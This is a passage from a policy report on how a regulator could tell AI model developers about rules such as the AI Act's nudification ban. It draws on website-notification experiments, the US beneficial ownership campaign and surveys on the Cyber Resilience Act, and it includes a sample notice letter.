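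The simplest way to rank models is by downloads, which are distributed very unevenly. Leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads, as Longpre and colleagues did, would still leave well over a million models, so a cut-off that low saves only about half the work. An authority can use the download counts to work out how many of the most-downloaded image generators account for, say, nine-tenths of all image-generator downloads.

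A campaign should sort models by task before popularity. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a detector of explicit images, which websites may use to moderate uploads. If a campaign about the nudification ban contacted developers in order of downloads, it would write first to the maker of a tool that helps prevent the harm.

Officials can instead rank models by capability, usually with the computing power used in training as a rough proxy. This suits dangers that only the largest models pose. It also tends to lead officials to companies whose models others build on. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had more models derived directly from it than any other model in the data. One conversation with Black Forest Labs about safeguards in its next version may therefore do more than a thousand letters to fine-tuners, although it would not change the copies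 they already have.

Neither ranking identifies a little-used model that somebody made to generate fake nude images of a classmate. Such a model may have eleven downloads and may have been trained in an evening on one graphics card. Ofcom, the UK's regulator of online services, had a similar problem with small websites. Its chief executive, Dawes (2024), told the government that Ofcom had set up a taskforce for "small but risky" services, with priorities such as child sexual abuse material and terrorism. Ofcom chose some of the services it supervised for their size and others for their nature. To find the risky ones, its staff looked for risk factors across thousands of services and studied user complaints, outside reports and information from partner organisations.

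Dawes wrote before the new safety duties applied, so the letter mostly describes plans. It does report that every adult platform, large or small, notified under an earlier law on video-sharing platforms had introduced age verification. But Ofcom already knew who those platforms were, so this result is better evidence about persuading small services than about finding them.

An AI authority could look for risky models in much the same way. It could take complaints from victims, read reports by watchdogs like the one that tested image tools on Hugging Face, search names and tags for words that suggest risky uses, and look through models derived from popular image generators. But uploaders write their own tags, many models have no card to search, and new models won't have drawn complaints yet. Someone who expects trouble will also choose a bland name, so these methods are better at finding careless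 people than those determined to hide. That is tolerable in an information campaign, because people who are hiding from a rule usually know about it already.

Personal contact is therefore worth the time for only a few developers. If finding, writing to and following up each one takes an hour, one official can deal with about 1,700 a year. Those hours should go to the developers of models that many others build on, the developers of the most popular releases of the kind the rule covers, and anyone flagged by a complaint or a test, however few downloads they have. Somebody has to rerun the ranking every month or so, because an obscure model may become popular in that time.

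The hosting platform can message everyone else who has an account, including Rui, without the authority learning his name. It should select recipients by what they have published, so that people who have published only a translation model do not get messages about nudification.

Neither the authority nor a platform will be able to contact some people, because they pass files around in chat groups, publish from their own servers, or no longer read the email address they signed up with. They can learn of the rule only in places they already look for other reasons, such as a forum, the release notes of their fine-tuning software, or the chat server where Rui gets his news.

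## Writing and sending the notice

Once an authority has found a developer, it has to decide what to write, who should sign it, and whether to send a letter or an email. The best evidence on these choices comes from a randomised experiment that Maass and colleagues ran with the German website owners whose addresses they had collected. They tested 18 ways of telling the owners about a legal fault on their sites and monitored which owners fixed it.

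### One fault and 18 messages

The fault was in how the owners had set up Google Analytics, a service that records how people use a website. None of them had turned on a setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses before Google stores them. A court in Dresden had ruled that this broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the German data protection authorities agreed. The researchers chose this fault because software could detect it from outside without false alarms, the fix was simple, and nobody had a good reason to refuse.

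In July 2019 the researchers randomly assigned 4,594 website owners to receive one of 18 messages or, as a control group, nothing. Each message was a letter or an email from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a law group at another university. In one version of the text, the researchers argued only that the fault harmed visitors' privacy. In another they explained that it broke the GDPR, and in a third they also mentioned fines of up to 4 per cent of annual turnover. The 18 messages covered every combination of medium, sender and text, and twice as many letters were sent as emails. All included a link to a free checking tool. Software scanned each site four times a day, and after about a month the researchers sent one reminder to owners who had not fixed the fault.

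After two months, 56.6 per cent of the notified owners had fixed the problem, against 9.2 per cent of the control group. The most effective message was a letter from the law group that mentioned fines, at 76.3 per cent, and the least effective was an email from the computer scientists about privacy, at 33.9 per cent. Most of the owners who responded to the first message did so within ten days. When the researchers scanned the sites again seven months later, only 3.5 per cent of those that had complied were breaking the rule again.

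The researchers mistakenly included the wording about fines in all the law group's reminder letters, even those to owners whose first letter had mentioned only privacy or only the GDPR. This makes the final averages less reliable for the law group, for letters and for the two milder texts. It does not affect the 76.3 per cent, because those owners were due to get the wording about fines anyway. The results from before the reminder show the separate effects more clearly.

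| What varied | Version | Fixed the fault before the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Letter | 44.4% |
| | Email | 33.7% |
| Sender | Law group | 45.0% |
| | Private citizen | 40.1% |
| | Computer science group | 38.6% |
| Argument | GDPR and fines | 49.9% |
| | GDPR | 43.4% |
| | Privacy | 30.4% |
| No message | Control group | 7.0% |

The differences between letters and emails, and between all three arguments, are larger than chance would explain. Among the senders, only the gap between the law group and the computer scientists is that large. The choice of argument therefore mattered most and the sender least.

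The mistaken reminders also produced an unexpected result. Of the owners who had ignored a first letter about fines, 45.3 per cent complied after the second, compared with about 30 per cent of those who received the wording about fines only in the reminder. Maass and colleagues suggest that the latter group recognised the letterhead and did not read on to the new threat. Some recipients later responded to a survey invitation by asking why they were being contacted about a fault they had already fixed. An authority that plans to start gently and become firmer should therefore put whatever is new in the first line of the second letter.

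Of the owners who had not complied when the reminders went out, 29.7 per cent then complied, compared with 2.4 per cent of controls over the same weeks. The researchers did not withhold the reminder from a random group, so some of these owners might have acted late anyway. But most of the response to the first message came within ten days, which suggests that the reminder caused much of the later increase.

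Postage cost about €5,000 in total. By the end, compliance was 11 percentage points higher among owners who got letters than among those who got emails. With about 2,600 owners getting letters, the difference comes to about 295 more complying, or roughly €17 in postage for each additional owner who complied. That is cheap if the authority has the recipient's postal address, as it would for Annelies but not for Rui.

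### The checking tool, the replies and the removals

Owners could type their site's address into the checking tool and see whether the setting was on. This helped because the setting was easy to get wrong. If an owner wrote "anonymizeIP" instead of "anonymizeIp", for example, Google ignored the misspelled setting without showing an error. At least 46.9 per cent of the notified owners appear to have used the tool. Of the sites that were fixed after a check, half were fixed within about two hours of their first check. People also used the tool to check some 12,000 sites outside the study, although the researchers had not advertised it.

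Every recipient got the link, so the experiment cannot show how many would have complied without it. *Make notifications great again* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2017) made that comparison for faulty nameservers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones. According to Maass and colleagues, offering a tool made no significant difference to the number of repairs. A tool can still save staff time and make a message more believable. An authority should say openly that it runs its own tool, whereas the German researchers pretended that theirs was unrelated to the senders.

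An authority also needs people to answer the replies. In the German experiment, 764 recipients, about one in five of those notified, responded with 946 emails, 41 letters and 56 phone calls. 204 people asked for help, 260 expressed thanks and 19 complained. Some of those who complained threatened legal action or tried to bill the researchers for their time. At the same response rate, 10,000 notices would bring replies from about 1,900 people.

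Thirty-two people asked whether the message was genuine, often using contact details they had looked up online instead of those in the message. In a survey afterwards, 69 per cent of respondents found the message trustworthy, though people who distrusted it were less likely to answer. Details that reassured some people worried others. Twenty-five respondents trusted the message more because it was a real letter, while 12 trusted it less, and one respondent wondered why anyone would bother to send a letter.

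Trust in the sender did not predict action very well. Respondents rated the private citizen the least trustworthy sender, but the citizen's messages worked about as well as the computer scientists'. Maass and colleagues suspect that recipients cared more about whether the sender might cause them trouble, since a stranger who mails a letter citing the law may be about to sue, but they did not collect data on this.

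Of the owners who complied, 36 per cent did so by removing Google Analytics altogether. For many this was no loss, since about a fifth of survey respondents had not known it was on their site. The equivalent for a model is deletion, which hardly matters for an abandoned experiment but can be a real loss if other developers rely on the model. The authority should therefore make clear in the notice whether it wants the model repaired or removed.

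### What other campaigns found

In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021) repeated the comparison of letters and emails with 1,359 German operators whose websites were leaking information. Letters did better again, by up to 25 percentage points. Longer descriptions of the danger did not make emails more effective, and in some cases they made letters less effective.

Larger campaigns have relied on automated email. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018) wrote to the operators of more than 20,000 websites. Some sites ran an outdated version of WordPress, a program for managing websites, and others had left their source code in a publicly readable folder. In *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, Utz, Michels and colleagues (2023) studied 159,035 sites and wrote to the operators of about four-fifths of them. Their emails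 covered exposed source code and several breaches of privacy law, including the lack of a privacy policy.

| Fault | How the researchers wrote | Measured after | Fixed, notified | Fixed, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics setting | Letters and emails to addresses found by hand | 2 months | 56.6% | 9.2% |
| Leaked information | Letters and emails to addresses found by hand | 1 month | 48.9% | 4.3% |
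| Exposed source code (2017) | Automated emails | 6 weeks | 24.1% | 13.0% |
| Outdated WordPress (2017) | Automated emails | 6 weeks | 16.5% | 14.2% |
| Exposed source code (2021) | Automated emails | 1 week | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| No privacy policy (2021) | Automated emails | 1 week | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Part of the gap between the German experiments and the rest arose because some messages never arrived. Utz and colleagues got at least one email accepted by a mail server for only 55.5 per cent of the sites they wrote to. The rate was 87.8 per cent for addresses taken from the websites and 33.8 per cent for standard ones such as "webmaster". Spam filters then remove more messages. Stock and colleagues put a trackable image in some emails and recorded an opening for 10 per cent of the sites whose mail went to Google, compared with 37 per cent of those using smaller providers. Several of the same researchers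 had found in a 2016 campaign that reaching the right person was a major obstacle.

But delivery is only part of the problem. For sites where a mail server had accepted a message, the statistical model of Utz and colleagues implies that about 13 per cent of notified operators had closed off their source code a month later, against 10 per cent of controls. The type of fault also matters. Utz suggests in CISPA's *Website operators take security more seriously than data protection* that security faults often take less effort to fix than privacy ones. Neglect was another problem for the outdated WordPress sites. Among operators who read the full report on the fault, those who fixed it had last updated their site 60 days earlier on average, against 115 days for those who did not. A notice about an AI model will probably be no more effective if the model's maker stopped logging in a year ago.

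Email can work well when handling such reports is part of the recipients' job. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes an email campaign to notify organisations hosting deceptive PDF files. In the notified group, 29.6 per cent of the files came down, compared with 6.1 per cent in the control group.

Researchers disagree about whether to mention fines. Utz and colleagues warned of fines in half of their notices and found that it made no difference. But even their milder notices on privacy faults cited the law, so they tested only the effect of mentioning fines as well as the law, which was 6.5 points in the German experiment. Their results don't contradict the larger gain of 13 points from mentioning the law. German owners also had a particular reason to worry, because competitors can send a formal legal warning and charge the recipient for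 it. It seems sensible to name the law in every notice and to mention fines briefly, if at all, since some of Utz and colleagues' recipients complained that the messages were threatening.

The results on senders also conflict. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, sent some warnings through Google's service for website owners and others from a university email account. According to Maass and colleagues, the choice of sender made little difference. Google is much better known than a law department, so fame probably does not explain the law group's success. Maass and colleagues prefer the explanation that recipients respond to someone who could plausibly take action against them. That would favour a regulator, but neither team tested a letter from one.

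Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) found in *You've Got Vulnerability* that sending reminders to the operators of insecure networks did not produce more repairs. Stock and colleagues found that a first reminder about exposed source code helped but a second did not. One reminder is therefore worth sending, and after that the authority should try another channel. Stock and colleagues tried post, phone calls, web forms and social media with 273 operators who had not responded to email. Thirty-eight opened the report and 19 fixed the fault. The whole trial, including another 91 unanswered emails, took about 60 hours of work.

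### What to put in the notice

A notice should open with the sender's name and status, and a way to confirm them without relying on the message itself. Recipients will look up the authority's number and call it, so the switchboard needs to know about the campaign. Utz and colleagues briefed their front office beforehand, and 14 people wrote to it to ask whether the emails were real. Another 35 wrote to the work address of the researcher who had signed them. The emails were in English but came from a German institute, which made some recipients suspicious. A notice should be in a language the recipient would expect from that sender.

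Next, the notice should explain why this person is receiving it. Among the 74 people who answered Utz and colleagues' question about the GDPR, a fifth thought it did not apply to their website. Some pointed out that they were outside the EU, although the law can cover foreign sites with European visitors. The researchers recommend explaining why the law applies to the particular site and identifying what triggered the notice, such as the name of a cookie. For a model, that means giving its name, version and test results.

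The message itself should contain the instructions. Li and colleagues got their best results by writing directly to the listed contacts with full details in the message. In Stock and colleagues' campaign, only 15 to 26 per cent of those known to have opened the email viewed the linked report, and several recipients said the link had made them suspect fraud. Their friendliest message had no link or technical detail and just asked whom to contact. Of the recipients with exposed source code, 20.4 per cent fixed it after that message, compared with 25.8 per cent after a plain technical email. A formal tone may help. *Language Formality in Security and Privacy Interfaces* (2023) reports that people were more inclined to comply with formally worded security prompts, although the study measured intentions rather than behaviour.

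The right amount of detail depends on the reader. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), on notices to web hosting companies, recommends tailoring the content to the recipient because ordinary users can interpret the same warning very differently. A hobbyist needs to know exactly what to do. Many of the German owners passed the message to a colleague or an outside contractor, so a firm may need a page it can forward.

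Neither Maass and colleagues nor Utz and colleagues tested deadlines, but three-quarters of the visits to Utz and colleagues' online reports came within 24 hours. People who respond at all tend to do so quickly, so a notice should ask for something they can do that day, even if the full repair takes longer. It should also state separately the date when the law applies and the date by which the authority wants an answer.

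The recipient then needs a way to check the repair and a named contact who can answer questions and correct the authority's mistakes. Utz and colleagues had 414 email conversations about privacy faults. Of these, 75 concerned suspected false alarms, and the researchers confirmed 33 errors. Their warning about fines also understated the maximum for lacking a privacy policy, giving €10 million instead of €20 million. A regulator could not dismiss such a mistake so easily, so a lawyer should read the final text, followed by somebody who has published a model.

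### A model notice

The following notice is for a fictional person who fine-tuned an image model and published it with a demonstration page where visitors can buy extra pictures. An authority could post the notice or ask the hosting platform to forward it.

> National AI Authority, 7 December 2026
> Reference: 2026-118
>
> To the publisher of Wardrobe-XL
>
> Your demonstration page for Wardrobe-XL can undress people in photographs. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has required safeguards against this.
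>
> The rule applies to you, even though somebody else trained the original model, because you offer the page to people in the EU and sell pictures through it. On 3 December a member of our staff uploaded a photograph of herself, typed a one-line request and received a realistic nude picture.
>
> Please switch the page off today. Before you switch it back on:
>
> 1. Block requests to undress people.
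> 2. Block nude pictures before visitors can see them.
> 3. Add an address where people can report misuse.
>
> To check your repair, use a photograph of yourself and try the ten requests on the enclosed sheet. None of them should produce a nude picture. Never test with a picture of a child, as this can be a serious crime.
>
> We are not asking you to delete the model. The rules for model files without a demonstration page are not yet settled. For now, please put a warning about this problem on the model's page.
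>
> Your demonstration page must also mark its pictures so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. The enclosed sheet explains how.
>
> Please tell us by 14 December what you have done. This letter is not a fine, and we have not opened a case against you. If you need help or think we have made a mistake, ask for Marta Nunes. You do not have to give your name. To check that this letter is genuine, look up our phone number yourself and quote the reference above.

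The sentence about fines is more cautious than the one Utz and colleagues recommend. They advise researchers to promise not to take legal action, but an authority may have to take it later, so it should not make that promise. The sentence about selling pictures matters because, if the publisher were an unpaid hobbyist like Rui, the authority could not be sure that the law applied and would have to write "may apply".

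This version also only works if someone has tested the page. In a notice to thousands of publishers, the authority would have to replace the test result with a description of the kind of model it is concerned about. It should also ask readers to run the check before changing anything, because many will have nothing to fix.

### Where the results may not carry over

Notices about AI models will probably achieve less than those in the German experiment. Software could detect the missing setting with certainty, but checking whether an image tool will undress people takes repeated tests and some judgement about which safeguards are adequate. More recipients will dispute the result, sometimes correctly. The website owners also lost nothing by changing the setting, and a quarter of those who used the checking tool and complied did so within about three minutes of their first check. A filter may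 take a developer days to install, slow the tool down and drive away paying users.

Marking pictures is the AI Act duty most similar to the analytics setting. If developers had a standard marking tool and a program to detect its marks, they could make the fix and confirm it in an evening. Writing a summary of training data is more like writing a privacy policy, and Utz and colleagues' notices had very little effect on privacy policies. Their emails often failed to arrive, so a well-addressed letter might do better, but an authority should not expect anything close to 56 per cent.

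The German website owners could also expect anyone with a complaint to find them through their imprints, the contact details published on their sites. A releaser known only by a pseudonym may worry less about legal language, and the authority usually cannot send them a letter. Repairing a model also does not fix copies that people have already downloaded, whereas changing the website setting removed the fault for every visitor.

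## Advertising, events and intermediaries

An authority can reach developers it cannot write to by buying advertisements, sending staff to events, or using intermediaries. An intermediary is a person or organization that already has the developers' attention and passes the message on, such as a foundation, a trade association or an accountant. The US Treasury tried all three methods in 2024, when it had to tell 32.6 million companies to report who owned them.

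### Telling 32.6 million companies

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. From January 2024, companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who controlled them or owned at least a quarter of them, and give each person's name, date of birth, address and identity document. They could file online for free. Companies founded before 2024 had until 1 January 2025, and those founded during 2024 had 90 days. Anyone who wilfully failed to report risked a fine of $591 a day and up to two years in prison.

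Unusually, the law applied to small companies but not to many large ones. Congress exempted 23 types of organisation, including banks, insurers, and firms with more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in sales. Most of these already answered to a regulator or reported similar information elsewhere. FinCEN therefore had to reach the companies that officials knew least about. It had no way to identify them all, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026).

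Members of the House of Representatives warned in June 2023 that press releases would not be enough, so FinCEN sent officials to speak at events. In July 2024 they met small-business advisers in Chicago, bankers from Louisiana and a Black chamber of commerce in Washington, and demonstrated the filing system online to thousands of people. FinCEN's *July 2024 Beneficial Ownership Reporting Outreach Activities* (2024) reports more than 145 events since January, which directly reached over 100,000 "stakeholders and groups".

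The 100,000 people reached equalled about 0.3 per cent of the number of companies. The events reached about 690 people each on average, so FinCEN would have needed about 47,000 events to speak to somebody from every company. It was counting on the audience to spread the word, and many of them were advisers with clients, but each of the 100,000 would have had to tell 326 companies to reach them all.

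The figure of 100,000 is doubtful. FinCEN officials later told Treasury OIG that they had reached an estimated 30,000 stakeholders through more than 200 events and other activities, which is fewer people and more events than in the earlier count. Perhaps one count treated an association as a single stakeholder and the other included its members. An authority should decide what it is counting before its first event, or nobody will know afterwards how many people it met.

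FinCEN began mass advertising in the first week of August, according to its *August 2024 Beneficial Ownership Reporting Outreach Activities* (2024). The television advertisement showed friends in a coffee shop discussing the rule that required companies to report beneficial ownership information (BOI). FinCEN also ran Spanish-language radio advertisements and others online and in print, according to Journal of Accountancy's *FinCEN uses TV ad to tell businesses about BOI* (2024). It published a toolkit of templates and sample texts for other organisations to use, and its 17 videos and webinars eventually reached 2.4 million viewers.

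Several sources give the number of reports FinCEN had received by different dates. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, gave Congress the July figure, according to Journal of Accountancy's *BOI requirements roll along despite concerns about too little outreach* (2024). The Tax Adviser's *BOI update* (2024) gives the November figure, PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports* gives the December figure, and CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025) gives the January figure. The final count comes from Treasury OIG.

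| Date | Reports filed | Share of the 32.6 million expected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2.7 million | 8% |
| Early November 2024 | 6.5 million | 20% |
| 1 December 2024 | 9.5 million | 29% |
| 16 January 2025 | 14.5 million | 44% |
| 31 December 2025 | 16 million | 49% |

Companies filed at least twice as fast between July and November as they had in the first half of the year. It is unclear whether the advertisements caused the increase, because they ran nationwide and left no group of companies without them for comparison. Phil Lam, a FinCEN official, gave a different explanation in November, saying that filings were tracking the number of companies founded that year, whose deadlines had already begun to pass. Then 8 million reports arrived in the ten weeks after early November, as the deadline for older companies passed.

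New companies were also easier to inform, because founders create them by filing a document with a state office, which can mention the federal rule then. States varied widely in how they used this opportunity. According to the Journal of Accountancy, South Carolina put a red banner at the top of its website, while Alabama appeared to have nothing.

### Ignorance, waiting and refusal

Half the expected reports never came. Some owners had probably never heard of the rule, but many others knew of it and thought it did not apply to them. In June 2024 Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells a filing service, surveyed 302 firms with fewer than 20 employees and less than $5 million in revenue. A third had to file but believed that the rule did not apply to them. Another 23 per cent were unsure, and only 39 per cent knew that it applied. According to a Wolters Kluwer vice president, many thought they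 had too little revenue or too few staff to be covered. In fact, the exemption based on size was for large firms.

Annette Nellen, a professor of accounting who gave talks on the rule, heard the same mistake from audiences, who asked her to confirm that a company with a single owner did not have to register. Nellen thought the law's stated purpose encouraged this, because somebody who has put one rental property into a company, and hears that the law is about money laundering, will wonder what it has to do with them. An AI authority could easily cause the same confusion if it advertises a rule by describing the worst offenders, because a careful developer may conclude that the rule is for criminals. The advertisement should describe the people the rule covers, in words they would use about themselves.

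Some owners heard of the rule, understood that it applied and waited for the courts. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline, a federal court in Texas suspended the reporting requirement. It was still suspended on 22 December, back in force on 24 December and suspended again on 27 December. The U.S. Supreme Court lifted one of the orders blocking it in January 2025, and a second order lapsed in February. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not fine domestic companies, and on 26 March FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted them.

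The exemption covered more than 99 per cent of those who had previously had to report, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026) from the GAO, Congress's audit office. The Treasury Department confirmed the exemption in August 2026 in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* and promised to delete the data that US citizens had already supplied. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) points out that the duty could return if they win.

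Businesses filed nearly 4.5 million reports between 3 December and 16 January, although filing was voluntary for almost all of that time. Sean Flynn, whose company helps businesses file, told CFO Brew that many clients had spent months working out who controlled what and wanted to be finished. Others had reports ready but held them back in case the courts struck down the law. Thomas Niederkofler, a partner in a property firm, had filed dozens of reports before the suspension and said, "I kind of wish I had known earlier that there were challenges". Better information would not always have produced more filing, because the owners who followed the news most closely had the best reasons to wait.

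Others refused to file. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 16 per cent of firms, and 36 per cent of those with revenue below $500,000, said they had no intention of filing. But these figures also include firms that did not intend to file because they believed the rule did not apply to them.

The number of filings does not show how many owners were in each of these groups. About 18 million expected reports were missing on 16 January 2025, and a missing report looks the same whether the owner had never seen the advertisement, had misread it, was waiting for a judge to rule or objected to giving the government an identity document. The expected total of 32.6 million was also only an estimate, and because one person may own dozens of companies, the number of reports filed is not the number of informed owners. FinCEN never got to enforce the main deadline and see who still had not filed. More advertising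 would have helped owners who did not know about the requirement, and a plain sentence about small firms would have helped those who wrongly thought they were exempt, but neither would have persuaded owners who were waiting for a ruling or refusing to file.

### Open-source developers and the Cyber Resilience Act

Company owners have a registration office and a tax return in common, but open-source developers, who are much closer to the people an AI authority needs to reach, often have neither. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep the software and connected devices they sell in the EU secure. It exempts non-commercial open-source development and puts lighter duties on "stewards", organisations such as foundations that give projects long-term support.

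The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, surveyed people in the industry about the Act in January 2025 (685 respondents) and again in January 2026 (843 respondents). It recruited the second group from its own subscribers, partner communities and social media, and accepted only people who knew what open-source software was and could describe their involvement with it. Most had technical jobs, and just under half lived in Europe. A campaign ought to reach people like these early, and developers with no link to any foundation probably know less about the Act.

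In 2025, 62 per cent of respondents were "not familiar at all" or only "slightly familiar" with the Act. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports a figure of 66 per cent a year later. The two samples differ enough that the rise may not be real, but the figure had certainly not fallen by much, despite a year of guides, courses and working groups. It was only slightly lower among Europeans, at 62 per cent, and reached 72 per cent among respondents in the United States and Canada. Lawson suggests that news about AI may have drawn attention away from the Act, and that people in computing do not look for new rules because governments have rarely regulated their work.

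The Linux Foundation asked 404 people who knew of the Act where they had learned about it, and let them choose several answers. Social media, blogs and other digital media were the most common source at 48 per cent, followed by open-source foundations at 39 per cent, events at 31 per cent and official EU channels at 25 per cent. Industry associations and standards bodies ranked lower.

Lawson concludes that community channels work best, which is plausible for developers but goes a little beyond the evidence. As Lawson acknowledges, recruiting respondents through a foundation will turn up many people who get their information from foundations. Respondents also named only the source that reached them directly. A blogger who explains the Act may have learned about it from the European Commission's website, so the official page may have informed people who never visited it. Nobody has compared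 what each channel cost. Still, an authority that relied only on its own website would have missed most of these respondents, even though they belonged to the well-informed minority.

People who knew about the Act often did not understand how it applied to them. Of those who knew about it, 41 per cent did not know whether they or their organisation had to comply, and 54 per cent did not know the difference between a manufacturer and a steward. Both figures had barely changed in a year.

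The uncertainty was worse among people who write open-source software without any commercial purpose. The Linux Foundation surveyed 109 of them and found that 61 per cent were unsure whether the Act could apply to their contributions and 13 per cent believed it might affect them. Only 27 per cent thought it did not, although legislators had deliberately exempted such work. Most planned to carry on as usual, but 22 per cent were worried, and 6 per cent (six or seven people) were thinking of contributing less or stopping. If that small group is at all typical, a campaign that publicises a law without explaining who is exempt will leave the public with less free software.

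Seventy per cent of these developers wanted a clear explanation of how the Act applies to individuals, 69 per cent wanted examples of situations where it does or does not apply, and 50 per cent wanted articles, webinars and workshops. Sixty people also answered an open question about what support was missing, and their most common request was for practical, step-by-step guidance. Others asked for training, affordable help for small companies, and plain summaries, but hardly anyone wanted more policy analysis.

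The Linux Foundation already offers a free online course on the Act that takes 60 to 90 minutes, and people who had come across it rated it 3.78 out of 5 for usefulness. But only 24 per cent of the 396 people who answered the question had heard of it, and 48 per cent had heard of none of the five resources and groups listed. Some of these people were on the Foundation's own mailing lists, so an intermediary's subscriber count is a poor guide to how many people it will inform. An authority that asks a foundation to pass on its message should ask how many members opened the last message it sent them.

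In *The CRA Readiness Reality*, Liu (2026) concludes that awareness campaigns alone are not closing the gap, and recommends reaching developers through conferences, community forums and the documentation of tools they use. Foundations can also misjudge how widely the Act is understood. In January 2026, the month of the second survey, the Eclipse Foundation (2026) announced that the open-source community had made significant progress in understanding the Act and was starting to put it into practice. That may have been true of the people in its working groups, but two-thirds of the Linux Foundation's respondents had yet to reach the stage of understanding it.

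### What intermediaries do well

An intermediary saves an authority the work of finding people and winning their trust. When Annelies's accountant mentions a new duty while going through her accounts, she has no reason to suspect a scam, and she can ask questions right away. A foundation can explain a rule with examples from software its members know. It may also hear from developers who would never call a regulator for fear of drawing attention to a mistake.

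Lawyers played this part in the American campaign. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of small firms, law firms were the leading source of awareness (32 per cent), ahead of websites (27 per cent) and word of mouth (22 per cent). The firms relied on lawyers three times as much as on accountants for help with complying, though FinCEN had directed much of its effort at accountants.

One reason may be that accountants were not sure what they were allowed to say. Their professional body asked for legislation to protect members from accusations of practising law without a licence. Maryland's attorney general advised in May 2024 that an accountant could probably give general information and fill in the form, but should generally not answer a question when the answer was uncertain and required legal judgement. Owners were most often wrong about whether they were covered at all, and an accountant could not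 safely answer that question in a doubtful case. FinCEN did not address the matter in its published answers until October, and even then it had to refer people to state law. An authority that wants accountants to explain an AI rule should tell them early what advice they may give, and give them somewhere to send difficult cases.

Outreach through advisers misses people who don't have one, and they are often the people who most need an intermediary. Nellen gave the example of an owner who sets up a company alone, puts a rental property into it and prepares the tax return without help. "How do they reach them?" she asked, and thought it would take something very direct. Nydia Velázquez, a member of Congress from New York, had similar doubts about reaching rural businesses and owners whose first language is not English.

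### What they add to the message

Intermediaries have their own aims, most often to sell something. Wolters Kluwer's press release about its survey describes the confusion of small firms, then turns straight to the company's own eligibility quiz. The quiz may well have helped, but a company that charges for filing has little reason to stress that most owners could file for free. Publicity also attracts fraud. Treasury OIG received 25 complaints about suspicious requests for money or information and judged 13 to be apparent frauds. Twelve of those seemed to belong to one scheme, whose organisers posed as a government body or sent official-looking forms. Four other complaints were about advertisements for genuine filing services, so recipients could not easily tell these from frauds. An authority that launches a campaign should state in every advertisement that compliance costs nothing, if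 that is true, and that it will never ask for payment.

Trade associations tend to add alarm. In November, NFIB (2024), an American small-business association, invited its members to an online event where they could find out whether they had to file and what it was doing to stop "FinCEN overreach". In December, NFIB (2024) began radio and online advertisements in Nevada for repeal of the law, and led its announcement with the penalties of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Those penalties applied only to people who wilfully broke the rule, and by then a court had suspended the duty to file. A worried owner might have filed at once, or might have been outraged and filed nothing, but nobody measured which happened.

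Lobbying also gives an association a reason to emphasise how little its members know. NFIB's *Opinion Editorial Highlights Burdens of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* states that 83 per cent of small businesses did not know the rule existed, and uses this as an argument for repeal. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 14.5 million reports filed by mid-January. The accountants' body also ran a resource centre about the rule while asking FinCEN to delay it for a year, partly because so few businesses had heard of it. Both requests may have been reasonable, but the organisations best placed to inform businesses about the rule could also use evidence of low awareness in their lobbying.

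Another association could give owners a very different impression. According to Small Business Majority's *2024 Beneficial Ownership Report* (2024), 68 per cent of owners who had already filed found it easy and only 18 per cent found it difficult. These figures also need some caution, because the association polled owners at the end of January 2024, when only the earliest had filed, and they probably had the simplest companies.

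An authority cannot and should not ask an association to stop lobbying, but it can supply a short text and ask the association to print it separately from its own opinions. The text should state who is bound, what they have to do, the date on which it was correct, and where to check for changes. The authority should also use several intermediaries with different views of the rule. If an association that opposes a law and one that supports it both print the same text, their members will have good reason to believe it.

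Volunteers do some of this work where no association exists. Indie and Community Web Compliance's *Your help is needed* (2025) is a newsletter issue for people who run small websites covered by the UK's Online Safety Act. It explains the four steps of a tool that Ofcom had released for assessing risks to children, and mentions a possible webinar with Ofcom staff. It also carries a request to complete a survey for a group campaigning to exempt very small, low-risk sites. The request is brief and its purpose is clear, so readers can easily tell the rule from the campaign to change it.

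Volunteer newsletters can miss important dates. The issue came out in September 2025, four months after Ofcom released the tool. It followed a long summer break, during which age checks became mandatory for sites that allow pornography and other harmful material. A regulator that depends on such a newsletter should send its writer a ready-made summary well before each key date, and have another way to reach readers if no issue appears.

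Broadcast advertising has a much smaller role in AI regulation than it had in FinCEN's campaign. A television advertisement will reach many small-company owners because there are so many of them, but very few people who see one about model documentation will ever publish a model. Advertising is better suited to the ban on nudification tools, because viewers who have no model of their own may still recognise such a tool and report it. For other duties, the same money would probably achieve more if spent on conference talks, podcasts and short explainers on the sites where developers read about new models.

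Rui would miss even most of those. He has no accountant or lawyer for his models and belongs to no association. His closest equivalent to an intermediary is the moderator of the chat server where he gets his news. An authority could send the moderator two sentences and a date to pin at the top of the main channel, so Rui would still see them after coming back from holiday.

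## Advice visits, help desks and online checkers

Rui can learn from two sentences pinned to a chat channel that a rule exists, but not whether it covers his models or what he should change in them. To find out, he needs a person to ask, a guide to read or a web page that takes him through the questions. Most of the evidence on what helps comes from hairdressers, car body shops and dry cleaners, because safety and environmental inspectors have been advising small businesses for decades.

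### Advice in person

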